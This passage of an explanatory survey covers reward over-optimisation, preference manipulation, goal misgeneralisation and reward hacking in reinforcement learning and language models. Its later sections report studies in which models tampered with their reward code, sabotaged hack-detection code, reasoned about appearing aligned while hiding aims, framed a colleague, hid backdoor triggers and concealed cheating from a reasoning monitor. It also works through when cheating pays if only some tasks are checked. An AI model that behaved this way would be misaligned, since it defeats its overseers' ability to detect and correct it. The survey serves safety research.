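Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not produce a better policy at a given KL divergence, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

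They attribute the decline mainly to the policy producing answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. Random errors in the proxy have a milder effect. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise with the same variance, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality. Selecting for high scores then improves quality by less than it raises the scores, but more selection never makes the answers worse.

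*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

### What retraining repairs

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the effect of retraining the reward model k times along the way. If α and β stayed the same and the distances covered in each round added up, the gold score would increase by βd log k. In the example, covering a distance of 20 in four rounds of 5 would give a gold score of 2.78, compared with 0.01 for a single round, because each round would stop before the score began to fall.

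Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their main reward model had 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the preferences. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They repeated almost every design eight times.

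After one round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 had negative gold scores. By the fourth round, the retrained reward models kept the score positive even at high divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. The average proxy and gold scores also became closer, with little further gain after the third round for most methods. But the full distributions of the two scores still differed more as each policy moved far from its starting point.

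Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, presumably because the old comparisons stop the model from forgetting faults that earlier policies had.

The starting policy mattered just as much. The best results came from discarding the trained policy after each round and starting again from the original. When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the original improved in every round with the same method of combining comparisons.

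A policy that restarts trains on only one version of the reward model, while a policy that continues has to unlearn what an earlier version rewarded. By then the continuing policy has also become less random, so it tries fewer alternatives. But these results don't isolate the harm from changing the reward, because the continuing policies also had up to four times as much training. Starting each round partway between the old and new policies worked better than continuing, but it did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most.

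The failure also doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' prediction, which applies only if each round covers a short enough distance. Wolf and colleagues ran a fixed number of steps, and they recommend stopping early if the same policy will be carried from one round to the next.

The gold model in both studies did not change, so the experiments show whether a learned judge gets closer to a fixed standard. They don't test what happens when people change their minds or approve of answers that only look right.

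### Judges that learn alongside the policy

Several recent methods keep updating how answers are judged during training. Some use a rubric, a list of written criteria for grading an answer. In *EvoLM* (2026), a rubric generator writes criteria for each question, and a separate judge model scores answers against them. Training alternates between the policy, which learns to earn high scores, and the rubric generator, which learns to write criteria that rank pairs of the policy's answers correctly. The judge model's parameters stay fixed.

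A rubric needs updating when the policy's answers all meet its criteria. Suppose the question is how vaccines work, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions antibodies. Once every answer does, they all get the same score, and GRPO, which compares answers within a group, gets no learning signal. Adding a criterion about immune memory would make the scores differ again. Skinner's trainer raised the standard for a pigeon in a similar way.

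*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) presents RACE, which switches between training the policy and training the rubric generator according to how well the scores distinguish between answers. Earlier methods trained both at once in a single model, alternated on a fixed schedule or made the two compete at every step. RACE produced criteria that were more specific and easier to verify, and fewer groups of answers gave the policy nothing to learn from. But a criterion can separate answers without measuring their quality, as when it rewards answers for including a date that would be irrelevant to the question.

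When the judge is trained alongside the policy, it is hard to tell whether both have improved or merely come to agree. If the average score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the answers may be better, the judge may be more lenient, or both may have learned the same mistake. As with any changing reward, a fixed outside measure can show whether the policy has improved. Researchers can check the judge by testing its early and late versions on a fixed set of answers that people have already rated.

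The methods differ in how they connect the judge to something outside the policy. *Cooper* (2025) uses problems with known solutions. The policy generates several answers, and a fixed rule selects one that matches the solution. Another language model then writes a wrong version of that answer, and the reward model trains on the pair. The rule keeps the correct examples reliable even if the reward model drifts. The wrong examples are a weaker safeguard, since the reward model might learn to recognise the other language model's style instead of its mistakes.

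*ARCO* (2026) trains agents for tasks with several steps. For the first few passes through the data, the policy learns only from the outcome of each attempt, while a rubric model learns to score individual steps. The step scores then become the reward. Each step is credited with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so steps scoring 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 receive 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 before a baseline is subtracted. Both models learn from the same attempts, so the rubric model's training data includes the policy's latest mistakes. The initial phase prevents an untrained rubric model from influencing the policy, but it does not guarantee that the rubric model stays accurate later.

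A judge is most likely to merely agree with the policy when the two share weights. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) presents Self-Guide, a method in which a language model writes a short comment to guide its next action. The program also turns the comment into a reward. If the model wrongly believes that a drawer is empty, it may skip the drawer and reward itself for doing so. The program therefore introduces this internal reward only after an initial stage and later fades it out.

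The paper tested the method in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, which simulate household tasks, science experiments and online shopping. Success in these environments does not depend on the agent's opinion. Writing the comments improved performance even when they were not used as rewards. Using them as rewards as well improved it further, beyond strong GRPO baselines at several model sizes. This is evidence that the policy got better at the tasks, but not that its judgements became more accurate.

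In another test, the researchers first trained a model to imitate the guidance, then used it in reinforcement learning. The gains were unstable or did not last, which supports updating the guidance during training.

### When the agent can change the judge

Unlike the gold model in the over-optimisation experiments, people can be persuaded. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose actions affect the preferences people use to judge them.

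Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which can include preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). The agent's action affects both the next state and the next θ:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Adding θ to the state would make the reward function fixed, but it wouldn't settle whether the person's past, present or future preferences should count.

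In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially values each step at 10 if the system does nothing and at −100 if it shows him the theories. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing them at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. If the system maximises the sum of the rewards Bob assigns at the time of each step, showing him conspiracy theories for three steps returns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing returns 30. Converting Bob therefore maximises the total reward, although he would initially object.

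Another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, separates three ways of judging. Derek wants to be a poet, but if his AI assistant encourages him to become one, he will hate it. If the assistant then leaves him alone, he will stop writing and want to be a poet again.

Suppose the assistant acts once a year for four years, and each action takes effect the following year. The ambitious Derek values each year as a poet at 10, the unhappy Derek values it at −10, and both value other years at 0. The −10 comes from the paper, and the other numbers are illustrative.

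| Assistant's plan | Initial preferences | Preferences at the time | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him every year | 30 | −30 | −30 |
| Encourage him for three years, then stop | 30 | −30 | 30 |

Under both encouragement plans, Derek is a poet for three years. The two plans are equally good by his initial preferences, while his preferences at the time favour leaving him alone. His final preferences favour stopping the encouragement just before the end, because he then becomes ambitious again and approves of his years as a poet. By choosing when to stop, the assistant in effect chooses the final preferences used to evaluate its plan.

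Each way of judging has drawbacks:

- Preferences at the time seem natural because they belong to the person living through each moment, but they can reward the agent for making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come close to this objective.
- Final preferences allow for hindsight, but they ignore any earlier objections. In Bob's case they favour conversion even if there is only one step. Standard RLHF resembles this objective because people rate answers after reading them, which can reward flattery or hiding information.
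- Initial preferences seem to remove the incentive to change people, but they can prevent legitimate changes of mind. They can also make someone miserable for the sake of an ambition that he no longer has, as with Derek.

Retraining the reward model does not necessarily help. If the system has already turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, his new feedback will favour more conspiracy theories. The retrained model may predict his preferences accurately and still preserve a change he would originally have rejected.

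Carroll and colleagues define an agent's influence on a person's preferences relative to how those preferences would have developed if the agent had done nothing. They use this baseline in some of the five other objectives they consider.

| Objective | Main objection |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have had without the agent | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences further, and still makes Derek a poet |
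| Use current preferences, but forbid any influence on them | It often leaves the agent with nothing useful to do |
| Consider only the immediate reward | It limits what the agent can achieve, and some harmful influence pays off at once |
| Treat one set of preferences as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the agent may still move the person away from it |
| Act only if every version of the person would find the agent's policy at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies, as in Bob's case |

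Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't solve the problem either. Converting Bob benefits the agent only from the third step, so a shorter horizon would protect him. Clickbait, by contrast, increases reward immediately but makes users distrust later recommendations. An agent that considers only the next step would always choose it, while one that plans further ahead can take the distrust into account. For a simple class of cases with two reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove that an agent judged at each step by the person's current preferences will favour influencing those preferences if its horizon is long enough and the influence raises the average reward afterwards.

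These are small constructed examples rather than experiments with people. They assume that the agent knows every possible reward function and how its actions would change a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since past and future preferences still disagree even when the agent has perfect knowledge.

They also show that the same mathematics can describe cases that should be judged differently. Suppose an AI trainer urges Diana to exercise when she is tired and does not want to be urged. Once she has exercised, she is glad and wants the trainer to keep urging her. The payoffs and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would find the trainer's influence more acceptable. A rule based only on payoffs and transitions could not allow the influence for Diana while forbidding it for Bob.

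## What agents keep from rewards that are later changed or removed

If a designer finds the corridor agent pacing to collect a bonus, they can remove the bonus immediately, but the agent keeps what it learned while the bonus was in place. Whether the pacing stops depends on why the agent was doing it.

### Exploits, habits and new situations

An agent that paces back and forth to collect a bonus of 3 for each step to the right is exploiting the reward. Once the bonus is removed, the agent will go back to walking to the goal if it still tries every action and updates its values.

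An agent can keep a habit after the bonus that created it ends if it no longer tries anything else. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 1, lever B gives 0.5 plus a temporary bonus of 1, and the agent's estimates for both start at 0. An agent that tries B first and then always picks the lever with the higher estimate never tries A. When the bonus ends, its estimate for B falls from 1.5 to 0.5, but its estimate for A is still 0, so it keeps choosing B. An agent that picked at random on 10% of its trials would already have learned that A gives 1, and would switch once its estimate for B fell below 1. In a neural network, loss of plasticity can make an old habit harder to replace.

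Designers also rely on agents keeping their habits, because shaping is useful only if the good behaviour continues without the shaping reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the good behaviour didn't last once the novelty bonus faded.

An agent can also carry a learned tendency into situations it never met in training. Suppose a flag marks the goal and stands at the right-hand end of every training corridor. "Go right" and "go to the flag" then earn the same return, so training can produce either policy. An agent that learned to go right will walk away from the flag in a corridor where the flag is on the left. A bonus for steps to the right may have made the agent more likely to learn this policy, but removing the bonus doesn't correct it, because going right is still optimal in every training corridor.

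*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, from a loss of skill. For example, the agent might still avoid obstacles competently but navigate to the wrong place. *CoinRun* (2023) formally defines goal misgeneralisation as an agent acting as though it were maximising another reward function, R′. This behaviour is also the best under the true reward R in the training environments, but not in the new ones.

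*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes agents that were rewarded for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. In tests with more keys than boxes, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need. Such agents might have collected unneeded keys more efficiently if they had been better at predicting the effects of their actions.

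Policy invariance is no protection against this, because the optimal policies that it preserves can include both "go right" and "go to the flag".

### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that compares two reward functions, such as the true reward and a substitute, or proxy. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under each. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

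J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function and a true reward function are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no two policies allow this, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

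This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and 1 under the second proxy. Suppose another policy cleans the attic and bedroom with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing. It is worth 1.2 both to the owner and under the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all random policies are available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one gives all policies the same value.

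The definition is much stricter than requiring only that the best policy is right. In the corridor with a bonus of 2, the best policy is still to finish, but the bonus is hackable because it reverses the order of two other policies. Pacing from state 3 has a return of 10.53 with the bonus and a task return of 0. An agent with an even chance of walking straight to the goal or going left forever has a return of only 6.40 with the bonus, but a task return of 4.5. A shaping reward from a fixed potential can't reverse the order of any two policies.

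*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict test for reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. An agent is reward hacking if it optimises the proxy and gets a lower true return than the base policy. In one simulation, where the proxy was the average speed of traffic, the agents learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving quickly but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill.

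If the base policy in the corridor chooses left or right by coin flip, a bonus of 3 leads to reward hacking, but a bonus of 2 does not. This second definition is closer to what a designer usually worries about, but it doesn't cover the policies an agent might follow before it learns the best one.

### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Faulty rewards are common in published research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They judged that 13 used reward shaping, such as rewarding the car for keeping to the centre of its lane or penalising lane changes. They studied eight of these 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping reward from the true reward or discussed policy invariance.

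The researchers also compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Nine papers gave enough detail for this test, and in seven of them the car that crashed earned the higher return.

It is easy to set a penalty too low. Suppose a car earns 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 3 for a crash. Crashing halfway returns 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked returns 0. Raising the penalty to 6 makes crashing halfway worse than staying parked, since it now returns −1. But a successful trip still returns 10, so driving beats staying parked on average unless the car crashes on at least 10 trips out of 11. For staying parked to be better whenever the car crashes more than once in 100,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about a million.

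Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine papers. Under every paper's reward, a car that crashed more often than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 could still get more reward by driving than by staying parked. Under the most cautious reward, this was true even at 2,000 times that driver's crash rate. One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety is not the right standard.

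A designer might defend a small collision penalty because a car just learning to drive would learn never to move if the penalty were a million. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves. They treat the temporary reduction as shaping and note that the best policy under the final reward is the intended one. However, they did not test this schedule, and the correct final reward doesn't guarantee that a car used to small penalties will learn to avoid crashes.

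The reward designers for eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained an agent, watched it and changed the reward until the result looked satisfactory. Knox and colleagues consider this appropriate for a separate shaping reward, or when the agent's behaviour teaches the designer something about the task. Otherwise, the reward may suit only one learning algorithm and one length of training.

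### Does the agent come to pursue reward?

How an agent responds to a corrected reward may depend on what it learned to pursue. Alex Turner argued in 2022, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a trained agent need not pursue reward at all. By an agent that pursues reward, he means one that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. His argument has five main premises:

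1. In training, the reward is a number that makes the agent more or less likely to act the same way in similar situations. It is not an instruction to seek reward.
2. The update strengthens whatever in the network produced the action. If a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up.
3. Early in training, an agent responds to things like rubbish and has no thoughts about reward for the updates to strengthen.
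4. Selecting agents for high reward doesn't favour those that pursue reward. If the goal is the only red object, agents that pursue the goal, red objects or reward all do equally well.
5. By the time an agent understands its reward button, it already pursues something else, such as a clean room. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning, so it has a reason not to.

Turner adds that proofs of convergence to the highest-reward policy don't refute this, because they assume far more exploration than any real agent could do; an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

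The first two premises fit policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and Turner later limited the argument to such methods. The third is doubtful for language models, which are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner acknowledged that he hadn't analysed that case. The fourth shows only that training doesn't single out agents that pursue reward, so training could still produce them. Turner also concedes that training on many unrelated tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, because those thoughts would be useful in every task, whereas a tendency to pick up rubbish helps in only one.

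The writer Gwern, whom *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites as Turner's main opponent, holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest examples are agents designed to plan by predicting the reward of each possible action and choosing the action with the highest predicted reward. A capable language model might learn to do something similar if working out what the grader rewards is the most reliable way to score well.

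Part of the disagreement is about whether the goal belongs to the trained agent or to the process that trains it. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while one that keeps learning also changes in response to feedback. Reward can guide training without being something the trained agent tries to obtain.

The two views predict different responses to a late change in the reward.

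| Situation | Agent with reinforced tendencies | Agent that pursues reward |
|---|---|---|
| It learns of the new rule before training on it | Acts as before | Changes immediately |
| It trains on the new rule | Changes gradually, mainly in situations like those in training | Has little left to change |
| It believes that nobody is scoring it | Acts as it did in training | May stop doing the task |
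| It can raise its score without doing the task | Usually ignores the opportunity | Takes it |

The test in the first row is a poor one for language models, because a model that has learned to follow instructions may change its behaviour when told about a new rule, whether or not it pursues reward.

### An early experiment with a sequence of gameable tasks

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious abuse. The first tasks rewarded flattery, and later ones let the models falsify a record of their own work. In a final test, which was never used for training, the models could change the program that calculated their reward.

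*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which learning easier forms of cheating made models more likely to attempt later ones. Some models altered their reward without having practised it, in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Denison and colleagues then retrained models not to cheat on the early tasks, which made tampering in the later ones less common but did not eliminate it.

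The low rate is evidence against the idea that these models generally pursued reward, since they had the opportunity in every trial. But the remaining cases show that correcting the reward on the tasks where a tendency began does not always remove it elsewhere. These were 2024 models in artificial tasks, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Anthropic's study of production training

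MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took coding tasks with known loopholes from the company's real training and described the loopholes to a model in extra training documents or in hints in its instructions. The model then learned through reinforcement learning to pass the tests without solving the problems.

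Once it had learned this, the model also behaved badly in tests unrelated to passing coding tasks. In 12% of attempts, it tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces harmful behaviour in unrelated situations.

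Anthropic then gave the model ordinary safety training with human feedback on chat conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent with tools.

Three precautions worked better: preventing the reward hacking, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still exploited the tests almost every time, but the prompting reduced its misalignment in other evaluations by 75–90%.

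The third result supports Turner's premise that the effect of a reward depends on what was going on in the network when the agent earned it. The reward function and the rate of hacking were about the same with and without the prompt, so the reward alone can't explain the difference in what the model learned. A plausible explanation is that the model had come to associate cheating with bad character, and the prompt gave it an innocent reason to cheat.

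One limit of the study is that Anthropic gave the model knowledge of the loopholes. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting the model to discover them unaided. Another limit is that outside researchers have no access to the model's weights or the full details of its training.

### Later replications and challenges

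Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the instructions included hints, all four models learned to exploit the tests under most training settings, even though the instructions also told them not to. In the four runs with the worst examples of misalignment, the average misalignment rate was only between 4.0% and 6.4%.

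Models that learned about the loopholes from documents had higher rates of misalignment, up to 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a scenario in which a model could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. One model did this in 65% of trials. Yet two of the four models never learned to hack from the documents alone. When the researchers combined documents and hints, the largest model became less misaligned.

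Yudelson and Ivanov found that reward hacking led to almost no other bad behaviour. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, without documents or hints, so the models had to find the loopholes themselves. Both learned to hack rewards often, and hacked more than before in some unfamiliar tasks. But they scored close to zero on Anthropic's misalignment tests, except for one that Kimi had also sometimes failed before training.

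The two models can still become misaligned, since both did when the researchers trained them to imitate examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the documents in earlier studies led models to treat reward hacking as a single trait of a malicious character. They also say their own training may have been too short or too narrow.

Their models also sought reward more often than before when it was obvious how to get it. But in less familiar tasks, they often tried one trick and gave up, even when a little searching would have revealed an easy way to score. This looks more like a collection of learned tricks than a general pursuit of reward, though the models may have been pursuing reward without the skill to find it.

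*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. In the five ordinary runs, the models learned to exploit the tests nearly every time, and their misalignment scores, each an average of ten measures, were between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored lower, similar to models that never learned to hack. Fixing the loopholes also prevented the increase in misalignment.

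They then tried to make a model safe in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then gave answers in favor of hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than the models that had not seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs. A model's stated views are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from later rewards.

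The evidence on inoculation prompts is also mixed. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues measured no benefit from them.

Reward hacking spreads to similar tasks more reliably than it leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on one kind of programming task also cheated on two other sets of problems, though less often on the harder set. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found differences between models. After training on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones more often whether or not the instructions asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

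### When a late penalty removes a behaviour

Penalising a bad behaviour leaves the reward for it in place, so the agent may find another way to collect that reward. Suppose the corridor agent earns a bonus of 4 for each step to the right and paces between states 3 and 4. The designer adds a penalty of 10 for stepping back from state 4. From state 3, walking to the goal now returns 4 + 0.9 × 14 = 16.6, but pacing between states 2 and 3 returns 3.6/(1 − 0.81) = 18.95. The agent's best option is therefore to pace one state further left. If the designer removed the bonus instead, pacing would earn nothing in any state.

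Whether a penalty deters cheating also depends on how likely the agent is to be caught. Suppose cheating on a task earns 1 more than doing it honestly, and a judge checks 10% of tasks and subtracts 5 for cheating. Cheating still gains 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average. With a penalty of 50, it loses 4 on average, so the agent does best to stop cheating unless it can tell which tasks the judge checks. If it can, it does best to stop only on those tasks, however large the penalty.

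Learning can produce the same split without any planning. Each penalty changes the policy most in situations like the one where the agent received it. Once the behaviour has become rare in those situations, the agent seldom receives another penalty, so training has little further effect on the behaviour elsewhere.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found such a remnant in a model that had become misaligned after learning to write insecure code. They trained it further on 10,000 ordinary, helpful answers, and its misaligned answers to standard questions nearly disappeared. The rate was about ten times higher, though only 0.41%, when the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training. The original model, before it was trained on insecure code, gave no such answers.

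Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training made the difference much larger. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% helpful answers gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% of the same questions in the coding format. A test that used only the standard questions would have missed almost all of the misaligned behavior.

Inoculation prompts had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers, with a prompt that asked for them. When they used the same prompt in later tests on other subjects, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned. These experiments trained the models on examples rather than with rewards, so the effect may be larger or smaller in reinforcement learning.

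Wang, Tian and colleagues describe two further cases. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when they saw a trigger, and this behaviour could survive several kinds of safety training. Training on adversarial examples sometimes helped a model recognise its trigger and hide the behaviour better. Baker and colleagues used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they included the monitor's findings in the reward, models could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

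An instruction has even less effect if the reward still favours the behaviour. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a strongly worded instruction never to exploit the tests. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, because it still earned reward. The models' reasoning never mentioned the instruction.

These studies suggest that a late penalty is most likely to work if it covers every situation where the behaviour occurs and the designer also removes the reward for that behaviour. None of them compares the same penalty introduced early in one run and late in another, so they can't show how much the delay matters.

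### Which precautions have evidence behind them

The risks call for different precautions, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Risk | Precaution with some evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exploits a shaping reward | Use differences of potentials, with 0 at terminal states | Whether the agent finds the best policy in the time available |
| Old rewards keep a habit alive | Recompute stored rewards after each change | How much the agent must explore after the change |
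| The main reward favours a harmful outcome | Compare the returns of outcomes that people can easily rank | Whether rewards that pass produce safer agents |
| Reward hacking leads to other misbehaviour | Close loopholes before training; in some models, use an inoculation prompt | Why the spread varies so much between models |
| Safety training works only in some situations | Vary the safety training, and test with prompts that resemble the original training | How to show that the behaviour is gone everywhere |
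| The agent comes to pursue reward itself | None | How to distinguish this from learned tricks |

A faulty reward can also be repaired during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy under its repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. Like policy invariance, this guarantee is about the best policy, so it doesn't show that an agent trained on the faulty reward will give up what it learned.

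If an agent pursues reward itself, correcting the reward might even make the problem harder to see. The agent would behave well wherever it expected the new rule to apply, just like an agent that had learned to do the task properly. To tell the two apart, researchers would need tests in which reward and task success clearly diverge and the agent doesn't suspect that its choice will be scored.
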